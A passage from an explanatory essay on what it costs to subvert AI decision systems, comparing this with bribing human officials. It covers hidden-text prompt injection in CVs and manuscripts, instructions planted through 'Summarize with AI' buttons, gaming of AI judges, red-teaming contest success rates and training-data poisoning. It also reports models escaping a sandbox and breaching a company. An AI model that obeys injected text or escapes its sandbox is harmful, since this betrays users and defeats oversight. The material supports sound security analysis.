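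Equal costs are a poor assumption when a decision controls a lot of money, as Raff and colleagues recognise. A court may be able to make an honest borrower repay a loan that a bank approved by mistake, while a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs c times as much as an ordinary mistake, their model gives a maximum acceptable loss of accuracy of

A × p × c / (1 − p + p × c)

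With the same accuracy and attack rate, the limit rises from 0.95 points to 8.7 points when an attack costs ten times as much as a mistake, and to about 48 points when it costs 100 times as much. But if only one decision in 10,000 is an attack, the limit is 0.94 points even when an attack costs 100 times as much. The case against robust models therefore depends heavily on the attack rate p, and a company that estimates p from its own history has to assume that attackers' incentives won't change. Before February 2026, Binance showed no sign of unusual trading in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period. Signs of it appeared within weeks of Polymarket's launch, which gave traders a reason to push the price.

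## What happens when an AI makes many small decisions that add up?

Each of Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts paid only $1, yet the traders whom Dai and colleagues suspected of pushing the price appear to have made millions by doing it again and again. Many AI decisions are similar. Nobody would pay much to change a single kettle recommendation or essay grade, but an adversary who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly. The swing value that matters is then the total across every decision the weakness affects:

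V = value per decision × number of decisions per day × days until someone closes the weakness

Suppose an AI shopping assistant buys 20,000 kettles a day for its users, and a manufacturer makes €5 of profit on each extra kettle it sells. If a weakness stays open for 90 days, V is €5 × 20,000 × 90, or €9 million, almost as much as the tram contract was worth to its winner. The manufacturer would gain the full amount only if it went from making none of these sales to making all of them. If a trick raises its share of purchases by four percentage points, its expected gain is €360,000. Closing the weakness after nine days would cut that to €36,000, even if the trick became no harder to carry out.

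Copies of an AI model also share weaknesses. A bribed clerk can influence only one office, so an applicant who wants favours from 200 offices has to find 200 corrupt clerks. If all the offices use the same model, a sentence that manipulates it in one office will probably work in many of the others. The applicant may also be able to test the sentence privately on another copy.

Copies of a model can still behave differently if their owners give them different instructions, and a supplier can change them all at once. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row of a shopping page until an update made it favour the top row. A seller who had paid for a place in the bottom row would have lost that advantage with every user of the new version. An update could also introduce a new weakness into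 every copy.

### From search rankings to AI answers

People have been trying to sway web search engines since the 1990s. A visit to a website may be worth only a few cents, but a high ranking can bring visits from everyone who types the same words. The market research firm Borrell Associates estimated that American businesses spent about $65 billion in 2016 on search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of moving a site up the rankings. That is roughly 20 times what organisations report spending on federal lobbying each year. Such estimates are rough, and much of the money pays for faster or clearer websites, which isn't subversion.

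Some evidence suggests that the rest affects what searchers see. Janek Bevendorff and colleagues followed the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. They reported in 2024 that higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimised, carry more links that earn the site a commission, and show signs of poorer writing. Google's changes to its ranking system reduced the spam, but mostly for a short time.

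Part of this trade has moved to AI answers, where it is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) defines it as shaping content so that AI answer engines retrieve, cite or name it. Places in these answers are scarce, since ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 pages it had retrieved. They are also becoming more valuable, because people click ordinary search links less often when Google displays an AI summary. The rates are 8% with a summary and 15% without one, according to research cited in *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古廿, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

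Chinese firms sell GEO packages for 9.9 yuan (less than $2) to several thousand yuan. Investors are backing larger companies elsewhere, including Profound, which raised $20 million and then $35 million in 2025, and its rival Evertune, which raised $15 million. These sums show demand for the service but not that it works. 古廿 points out that an SEO customer can at least check a site's ranking, whereas an AI answer can change with the model, the account or the wording of the question.

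AdNews' *Marketing to the machines* (2026), an opinion piece by the co-founder of an Australian media company, relays a report that two publishers, Time and Axios, are now also selling advertisers the benefit of their prominence in AI answers. It dismisses most of the GEO industry as snake oil.

Some companies do more than shape their own pages. Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons that carry hidden instructions, such as one telling a user's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the instruction reaches the assistant's memory, one click could influence many later answers and decisions. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools for making them were available.

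Getting a false claim into an AI answer can take very little effort. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC technology reporter Germain describes taking 20 minutes to make both systems tell people that Germain could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. The experiment followed a tip that an article on one's own website could be enough, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Presumably few other pages competed on that subject, whereas a bank that wanted an AI to recommend its mortgages would face rivals making the same effort.

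### What one sentence is worth to a seller

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) put a monetary value on the effect of a seller's words. They showed an AI model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the price disadvantage the sentence can offset. The table gives the results for headphones.

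| Sentence added to the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

With GPT-4o, the best-seller claim offset a price increase of about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. The figures for Claude Sonnet are low because it reacted strongly to price, so a small increase was enough to outweigh the sentences. At equal prices, it still tended to choose the product that experts had recommended. A seller whose price matches its rivals' could therefore gain a lot from a sentence that appears almost worthless in the table.

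Part of the effect may be reasonable, because a product that 10,000 people have chosen may be better. Buecheler and colleagues treated every claim as true, but the same sentence becomes subversion when a seller invents the customers, and the test did not require the model to check. The premiums also varied widely between products, so the ranking of the sentences is more reliable than the exact percentages.

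Allouah and colleagues tested sellers' influence in a mock online shop with eight products on a page. They had an AI rewrite one product's description once, using data on competitors' sales. The new description produced a significant gain in market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. In the kettle example, gains of that size would be worth €225,000 to €540,000 over 90 days. The shopping models couldn't open product pages or read outside reviews, either of which might weaken the effect in a real shop.

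Sellers of software may have even more to gain, because AI agents often choose which program to use for a task. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which edits to a tool's description made two models use it more than ten times as often.

These gains depend on rivals not doing the same. Buecheler and colleagues cite research on AI search assistants in which sellers could promote their own products and discredit their competitors' products. As the attacks spread, recommendation rates fell for all products. Each seller does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but when they all attack, they all end up worse off, like the four tram bidders.

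### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants can try to influence screening software with the same white-on-white text that a tram bidder might use. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ and flagged 2,030, or about 1%, for prompt injection. Manual checks suggest that 86% of the flags were correct, which would lower the rate to about 0.9%, not counting any cases the detector missed.

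More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, rather than instructions to the AI. The practice is older than today's language models. Between 2019 and 2023, hidden text appeared in 0.6% to 0.8% of the CVs in the longer-running of the two data sets, when many applicants were presumably trying to fool simpler keyword filters. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024, which Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute to publicity about prompt injection, and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the other data set, the rate also fell, but the number of manipulated CVs kept growing because more people were applying.

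Other counts are higher. The staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star (2025). Fortune (2025) reports a survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse in which 41% of US job seekers admitted to using hidden text or prompt injection. But Greenhouse found white text in only 1% of the CVs it processed in the first half of 2025, according to Entrepreneur. The survey would count someone who tried the trick once, even if their later CVs didn't contain it. Greenhouse handles 300 million CVs a year, so even 1% would be 3 million.

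An experiment suggests that applicants can improve their ranking by adding text to a CV, at least while few of them do it. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked two models to rank ten equally qualified applicants for an IT support job. Adding one line of unsupported praise to a single CV moved it up by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 0.6 places with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini moved a CV up 2.4 places when it contained an explicit instruction to rank the applicant first. With DeepSeek, the benefit almost disappeared once eight of the ten applicants did it.

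When half the applicants had ten years' experience and half had five, the instruction moved a less experienced applicant up 6.5 places in DeepSeek's ranking. An employer could therefore lose more when weak candidates manipulate the ranking than when equally qualified ones do.

Some employers have updated their software to look for hidden text. HRreview quotes one recruiter who rejects any application that contains it, and another who phoned an applicant after finding a hidden instruction and got "a bit of an apology, a bit of a laugh". The second recruiter said some managers see the trick as a sign of original thinking, so the expected penalty for using it may sometimes be close to zero.

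### Hidden instructions to scientific reviewers

Scientists face a similar temptation because some reviewers use AI to assess papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv in July 2025 that contained hidden instructions. Some of the instructions simply demanded a positive review. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed authors who used different wording or removed the text before posting to arXiv.

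For comparison, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and accepted 26.6% of them, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Acceptance there can help a researcher's career, yet the known cases are very few.

Authors who hide prompts in their papers face harsher penalties than job applicants do. ICML's 2025 statement, quoted in Willison (2025), calls hidden prompts scientific misconduct even though the conference forbade reviewers to use AI. It compares them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. The 2026 policy of ICLR, another leading conference, also classes them as misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). ICML's 2026 rules list prompt injection among the abuses that can bring "cascading desk rejections", which suggests that an author could have more than one paper rejected.

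The Transmitter reports that the organisers of ICML and NeurIPS, another major conference, also hid prompts in submitted papers to catch reviewers who were using AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 reviewers who had broken its rules on AI. ICML rejected these papers for misconduct in reviewing, not because their authors had hidden instructions in them.

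Even if hidden text is banned, authors can still tailor their visible text to score well with an AI reviewer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. This would be hard to punish because good editing can look the same.

### What changes an AI judge's verdict

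In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a related weakness in AI judges, models that grade the work of people or other AI systems. They added persuasive remarks to incorrect maths solutions, such as a claim that the method matched reasoning the judge had approved before. All 14 judges were susceptible, and larger models weren't much safer. Scores rose by up to 8% on one set of problems, but most increases were smaller, and appeals to pity sometimes lowered the score. On a five-point scale, 8% of a typical score is about a third of a point. That would matter mainly to students close to the pass mark, but a widely used grading system could grade thousands of them.

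False accounts of progress had a larger effect. *Gaming the Judge* studied judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on the web. The researchers changed the agent's written reasoning but not its actions or the screenshots. With GPT-4o or GLM-4.1V as the judge, this increased the share of failed tasks judged successful by 20 to 30 percentage points. The increase was about 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the reasoning reduced its increase from 27 points to 18.

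Arguing with a judge after its decision can also change the result. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. When they then argued for the rejected answer, the judges reversed 49% of their decisions. When they instead chose which answer to support without regard to the original decision, only 19% of decisions changed, and the judges didn't move towards the supported answer any more than when asked neutrally to reconsider. The challenges seem to have made the judges' decisions less stable without steering them towards a particular answer. This could still help a losing party if the system lets it argue after the decision, because with only two options any reversal favours the loser.

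Telling an AI judge what depends on its verdict can make it more lenient. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to mark another AI's responses as safe or unsafe, sometimes adding that the scores would lead to that AI's retraining, shutdown or release. In the largest shift, the share of subtly harmful responses that one judge marked as unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Most shifts were much smaller, and a few went the other way. The researchers added the sentence to the judge's instructions, which an outsider usually can't edit, so the risk may come more from an operator who mentions the stakes than from an attacker.

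These experiments mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may respond differently. The experiments also measure how well an attack works once someone tries it, not how often people would try.

### High stakes or cheap attempts

The CV data are the best test of whether people try harder when more is at stake. Executives, who have large salaries to gain, hid text more often than average, but so did entry-level applicants, and managers hid it least often. Across levels of education and experience, the rates ranged only from about 0.6% for people with PhDs to 1.4% for those with 15 to 20 years' experience in one of the data sets. Pay probably differs much more between these groups, so the value of the job seems to explain little about who cheats.

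Low effort and low risk explain more of these attempts than the value of the job does. Adding a line of white text takes a minute, and the usual penalty is losing the application, which matters little to someone who was unlikely to get the job anyway. If a job is worth €5,000 more to an applicant than the next best option, rejection costs an average of €100 to someone with a 2% chance of getting it and €2,000 to someone with a 40% chance. Low cost also seems to have mattered more than the prize in the Freysa contests.

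The stakes may have more influence on how much effort goes into each attempt. Zhang and colleagues found only readable keywords and instructions in the CVs, and none of the computer-optimised attacks developed in laboratories. One applicant has too little to gain to pay for developing such an attack, but a company with many customers can spread the cost. If a method costs €200,000 to develop and brings each seller €50,000, no seller would pay for it alone. A GEO firm could charge 100 sellers in different markets €10,000 each and collect €1 million. If all 100 sold kettles, most of the benefit would disappear because they would be competing with each other.

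## What does it cost to subvert an AI system today?

Companies that build AI systems provide the clearest prices for subverting them, because they pay outsiders to try. Some sponsor red-teaming contests, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. Others offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Criminals may face higher costs than contestants, because they have to avoid getting caught and usually know less about the target.

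### Fooling a model through its inputs

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the best-documented contest over three weeks in late 2025, with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people tried prompt injection on AI agents that read emails, web pages and code. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its reply to the user gave no hint of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline.

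The participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or once every 31 attempts. The odds varied greatly between models. Dziemian and colleagues counted attempts rather than hours, so the last column of the table assumes each attempt takes two minutes of work at $60 an hour, or $2.

| Model | Success rate per attempt | Attempts per success | Assumed labour cost per success |
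|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 200 | $400 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 100 | $200 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 77 | $154 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 21 | $42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 | $24 |

A real attacker would probably need more attempts. The participants could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger. A tram bidder wouldn't normally know how the city had set up its scoring system.

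The averages also hide large differences between scenarios. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They made about 12,000 attempts on that model, roughly 320 per scenario, and every attempt failed in the other 24 scenarios. An adversary who wants one particular decision could spend far more than $400 and still fail.

An attack that works once can often work again. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally succeeded against, at least half worked a second time. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One template needed only small changes to succeed in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If an attack costs $400 to find and then works on half of 1,000 similar decisions, each success costs 80 cents.

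Prize money is a poor guide to these costs. The contest's $40,000 pool comes to $4.63 per successful attack, well below the assumed labour cost for even the easiest model. Many participants probably competed for practice or for fun, and contests often give most of the money to a few winners. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest that paid $8,000 for first place and $250 for seventh, plus $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge.

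Prize pools also depend on what sponsors will offer. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a contest in March and April 2025 had a pool of $171,800, more than four times that of the contest later that year. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 by October 2026.

Newer models seem harder to fool, at least within some families. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, and 45% of them worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This gap overstates the improvement, because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro but had no chance to attack Gemini 3 Pro.

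A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to subvert. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. All the models in the table date from 2025, so their prices are already old. Gray Swan had run the contest five more times by the end of August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

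### Poisoning the training data

Older estimates of the cost of data poisoning, some as low as tens of dollars, are based on web datasets and addresses from a few years ago and aren't current prices. The number of poisoned documents an attack requires is a more useful measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that about 250 were enough to compromise models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. Smaller experiments found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job.

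Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger datasets more expensive to poison. The datasets in the experiment ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Suppose each document has 1,000 tokens and an attacker pays $5 to write and publish it. If poisoning required 0.01% of the documents, the attacker would need 600 for the smallest dataset and 26,000 for the largest, so the cost would rise from $3,000 to $130,000. If 250 documents are always enough, the cost would stay at $1,250.

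Larger models often serve more people and make more decisions, which raises the swing value, V. If the number of documents needed to poison a model stays fixed even for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, poisoning would therefore become a better bargain for attackers as models grow.

The $1,250 covers only writing and publishing the documents. The attacker also has to get them into the training data and past any filters, then wait for the developer to train and release the model. An attack that makes a model favour one bidder's name may need a different number of documents. In the city's tram tender, it might be cheaper for a bidder to add documents to the old bids that a supplier uses to fine-tune its scoring system, if the bidder can do so.

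### Breaking into the computers around the model

An adversary can attack the software that feeds data to the model or stores its answers, rather than the model itself. This usually requires a flaw that the software's owner doesn't know about, unless the adversary can bribe an insider to give them access.

In August 2026, the software hosting company Vercel offered rewards for breaking out of its sandbox, an isolated environment in which customers' AI agents run code. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) lists rewards of $1,000 to $5,000 for a minor flaw, $10,000 to $25,000 for a serious one, and $25,000 to $50,000 for a critical one that would let an attacker read or change another customer's data. The programme was due to end on September 1 or when it had paid out $1 million.

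OpenAI raised its top bug bounty reward to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Only exceptional findings qualify for the maximum. Higher rewards could mean that flaws have become harder to find or that they would do more damage, so they don't prove that attacks have become more expensive.

A criminal would probably have to pay more than the bounty for a flaw, because the finder would be giving up a legal sale and risking prosecution. But an attacker with a capable AI model may not need to buy one. Firerun reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, using eight or nine previously unknown flaws in one piece of software, and then breached the AI company Hugging Face. At Vercel's rates for serious flaws, eight would cost between $80,000 and $200,000, although prices can vary widely between pieces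 of software.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the median cost of a complete break-in as $168 and the median time as 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

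The price had fallen quickly. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, had a median cost of $429 and took 42.6 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, though the institute said it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders. A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start, although they had no login details. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

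The $168 therefore excludes the cost of gaining initial access and avoiding detection. Most attackers also can't get that price, because OpenAI offers a less restricted version only to approved security users and monitors their use. An attacker who wanted to change a tram bidder's score would still have to find the right records and alter them without anyone noticing.

Models that anyone can download are less capable, but they are cheaper and harder to control. The Decoder reports 2026 figures from the institute for one long run on a simulated network, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the downloadable model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheap run may fail, so it is more informative to compare costs on individual tasks that both models solved reliably. On those tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $12.50,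 or 45 times as much.

Downloadable models trailed the leading ones by about seven months in one of these tests. If that gap held, a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would be available to download in mid-2027. However, the AI Security Institute warns that its results can't be used to predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

### Which targets become worth attacking

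Cheaper attacks make less valuable targets worth attacking. In the model from Guo and colleagues, an attack that costs C and succeeds with probability p is profitable only if the prize, V, is greater than C/p. If the cost falls a hundredfold and the chance of success stays the same, the minimum prize that justifies an attack also falls a hundredfold.

| Chance of success | Lowest stake if an attempt costs $100,000 | Lowest stake if an attempt costs $1,000 |
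|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $10,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $2,000 |

Small payments usually outnumber large ones, so as attacks get cheaper, the number of worthwhile targets can grow much faster than their total value. Suppose a company uses AI to approve invoices, and each year it receives 20 invoices worth more than $1 million and 5,000 worth between $10,000 and $1 million. If each attempt cost $100,000, an attacker with a 10% chance of success would target only the 20 largest. At $1,000 per attempt, all 5,020 would be worth attacking.

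Lower costs also let an attacker make more attempts. A budget of $100,000 would cover one attempt at the old price or 100 at the new one. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. But attempts on the same system may all fail for the same reason, as they did in the 24 scenarios that nobody solved with Claude Opus 4.5.

An attacker who can keep trying until an attempt succeeds will spend C/p on average, the cost per attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. This is also the lowest stake worth attacking. At the assumed $2 per attempt, the attacker would spend an average of $400 to subvert Claude Opus 4.5, whether the stake is $1,000 or $1 million.

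The C/p formula leaves out punishment, which can make cheap attacks matter much less. With an expected penalty, the lowest worthwhile stake is

(cost + expected penalty) / ΔP

The dishonest tram bidder had a success gain, ΔP, of 0.40 and an expected penalty of €1.5 million. If the attack cost €100,000, the bidder would need a swing value of at least €4 million to break even. Cutting the attack's cost to €1,000 would lower that threshold by only about 6%, to €3.75 million. For an anonymous criminal who expects no penalty, the same cut would lower the threshold a hundredfold.

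Guo and colleagues think tougher law enforcement may eventually raise the expected penalty, but they also expect AI to make attacks stealthier. If the bidder's chance of being caught fell from 10% to 1%, its expected penalty would be €150,000. A €1,000 attack would then be worthwhile at a swing value of about €378,000 or more, which is the profit on a contract of just under €3.8 million at a 10% margin.

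Guo and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because an attacker can usually fail and try again, while a defender can be defeated by missing a single attack. At the time, models rarely solved expert-level hacking challenges. The Zero Energy result supports their prediction that attacks would become cheaper, but nobody was defending the network in that test, so it can't show which side has gained more.

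### Where attacks have become harder

Some defences have improved enough to offset part of the fall in costs. OpenAI reports that in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 requests on average to get help from Astra, up from between two and three for Sol. These refusals make Astra harder to use against other systems, but an attacker can use a downloadable model instead. The tests also don't show whether Astra itself is harder to fool with a dishonest bid.

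The best models still fail against the hardest targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems, and its successful runs cost much less than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category, so the tests don't show what a successful attack on those targets would cost.

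Choosing a more resistant model can also make a large difference. In the Gray Swan contest, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was one-seventeenth of the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the lowest worthwhile stake is C/p, switching from Gemini to Claude would raise that stake 17-fold, enough to offset a 17-fold fall in the cost of an attempt. If the cost fell a hundredfold, the lowest worthwhile stake would drop to about a sixth of its original level even with the switch.

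Low success rates can be misleading if the attackers didn't have time to adapt. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* as evidence that attackers who adjust to a defence can easily beat defences that had stopped every attack in tests. In their own contest, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts for every model, including Claude Opus 4.5, and attackers showed little sign of running out of ideas when the contest ended.

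## Is an AI harder to corrupt than a person?

Before the city used AI, a bidder who wanted to win the tram contract corruptly would have had to bribe the officials who scored the bids. To judge whether an AI is harder to corrupt, we need to know how much it costs to bribe such officials. Bribes are secret, so reliable figures are rare. Some of the best come from Peru, where a spy chief kept receipts for the bribes he paid.

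### What a Peruvian spy chief paid

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's secret police in the 1990s and, in practice, much of President Alberto Fujimori's government. He bribed judges, politicians and the media, made many of them sign receipts or contracts, and filmed the negotiations. In *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), McMillan and Zoido used these records and later testimony to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori re-elected.

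| Who took the bribes | Typical monthly bribe | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
| Owners of the main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million for all channels |

The figures for judges are the least certain, because McMillan and Zoido had incomplete data and had to assume the payments were monthly. The table also leaves out favours such as promotions, help with lawsuits and government advertising, so television probably cost even more than it shows.

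Television owners were richer than judges, which explains part of the difference. A few thousand dollars a month was two or three times a senior judge's salary but would have meant little to a channel owner. However, the channels were deeply in debt, and McMillan and Zoido think the owners' bargaining power mattered more than their wealth.

In 2000, Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos had 69 opposition members to choose from and could ignore anyone who asked for too much. He paid 12 of them to switch parties, two more than he needed, so no single defector could threaten to take the majority away. Three of the five Supreme Court judges were enough to win a ruling, but he needed every widely watched television channel because any one could broadcast a scandal the others had agreed to ignore.

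Television could also do the government more harm. When it reported an abuse, millions of people learned of it and knew that others had too, which made mass protest more likely. Montesinos did not bribe one small cable channel. In September 2000 that channel repeatedly showed a tape of him paying a congressman $15,000, other channels followed, and the government collapsed.

These prices suggest that bribes should rise with the stakes when the briber can't easily replace the person being bribed, because that person can demand a share of the swing value, V. A judge who is easy to replace gets little more than the minimum they would accept, even if the ruling is worth millions. An AI system can't bargain for a share, so the cost of fooling it need not rise with the value of the contract.

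### A login for $2,700

In 2025, a small bribe helped criminals carry out one of Brazil's largest bank thefts. João Nazareno Roque worked at C&M Software, which connects smaller banks to PIX, the central bank's instant payment system. He told police he had sold his login to hackers, according to The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*. According to CyberInsider, investigators say he got 5,000 reais for the login and another 10,000 for further technical work, about $2,700 in total.

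Early on the morning of June 30, the gang made hundreds of fraudulent transfers through PIX, according to a LACNIC timeline. Reports differ on how much it took. *IT Worker arrested for selling access in $100M PIX cyber heist* (Paganini, 2025) puts the total at more than 540 million reais, CyberInsider at about 800 million, and Cybersecurity Help's *Brazilian programmer arrested for role in $185 million bank hack* at 1 billion. The gang therefore took between 36,000 and 67,000 times the bribe. Investigators froze about half the money, according to Bitdefender, but even half of the lowest figure is 18,000 times what Roque received.

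Besides paying the bribe, the gang had to plan the transfers and find accounts to receive them. According to LACNIC's timeline, a payment company that received 45 million reais had been founded less than three weeks before the theft.

Roque's price may have been low because he didn't know what his login was worth, or because the hackers could have approached a colleague if he had asked for more. The bribe also bought initial access, which the $168 cost of breaking into the Zero Energy test network did not include.

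### Nothing to offer and nobody to threaten

When Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made the AI system Diella a minister, he said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). An AI system has no debts and no family to protect. The gamblers who sent death threats to the journalist Emanuel Fabian could not have frightened a program that reported missile strikes.

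AI models may also resist ordinary persuasion better than people do. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) asked seven models and 1,201 US adults to advise an investor. Six of the 12 possible investments were ones no adviser should recommend, such as a scheme promising 40% a year with no volatility. Each person advised on one investment, and the models took part in 3,360 conversations.

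The investor first either asked for an honest assessment or sounded enthusiastic. If the adviser gave a warning, the investor sent another message pressing for a different answer, for example by mentioning research or other people who had invested.

| What the adviser did | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a fraudulent investment at the start | 13–14% | 0% |
| Dropped a fraud warning under pressure | 15.7–25.5% | 0–7.9% |
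| Endorsed a sound investment at the start | 78.3% | 44.1% |

The models gave almost no warnings about the sound investments, so they were not simply warning about everything. But they were much slower than people to recommend those investments, and such caution can lead investors to miss out on them.

The gap under pressure may be smaller than the table suggests, because the human figures come from participants' own reports of whether they were still warning the investor. When the investor had started out enthusiastic, 15.7% to 16.9% of participants said they had dropped their warning, but an AI judge that read what they had written put the share at 4.1% to 12.3%. The judge's figures exclude people whose answers were too short or off topic, or who declined to give an assessment. Powdthavee also recruited ordinary adults, and professional advisers with a licence to lose might have done better.

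The models responded very differently to the second message. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.3 points on a five-point scale, while those from Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly stronger. In a further test, instructions to maximise user satisfaction weakened the models' warnings by 0.44 points, although every response still included a warning. Whoever writes a model's instructions can therefore affect its advice without defeating any safeguard.

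This is good evidence that many AI models can resist a pushy customer, but not that they can resist bribery or a determined attack. Nobody offered the advisers money. The second message was chosen at random from a fixed list of five, whereas an attacker would look for the one that worked best and could start a new conversation after each failure. If every attempt had an independent 7.9% chance of success, the highest rate for the models, an attacker would need about 13 attempts on average.

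### Which human restraints carry over

People can refuse bribes because of conscience, fear of prison, the risk of exposure, or doubt that the briber will keep their word. An attack on an AI system weakens some of these restraints and removes others.

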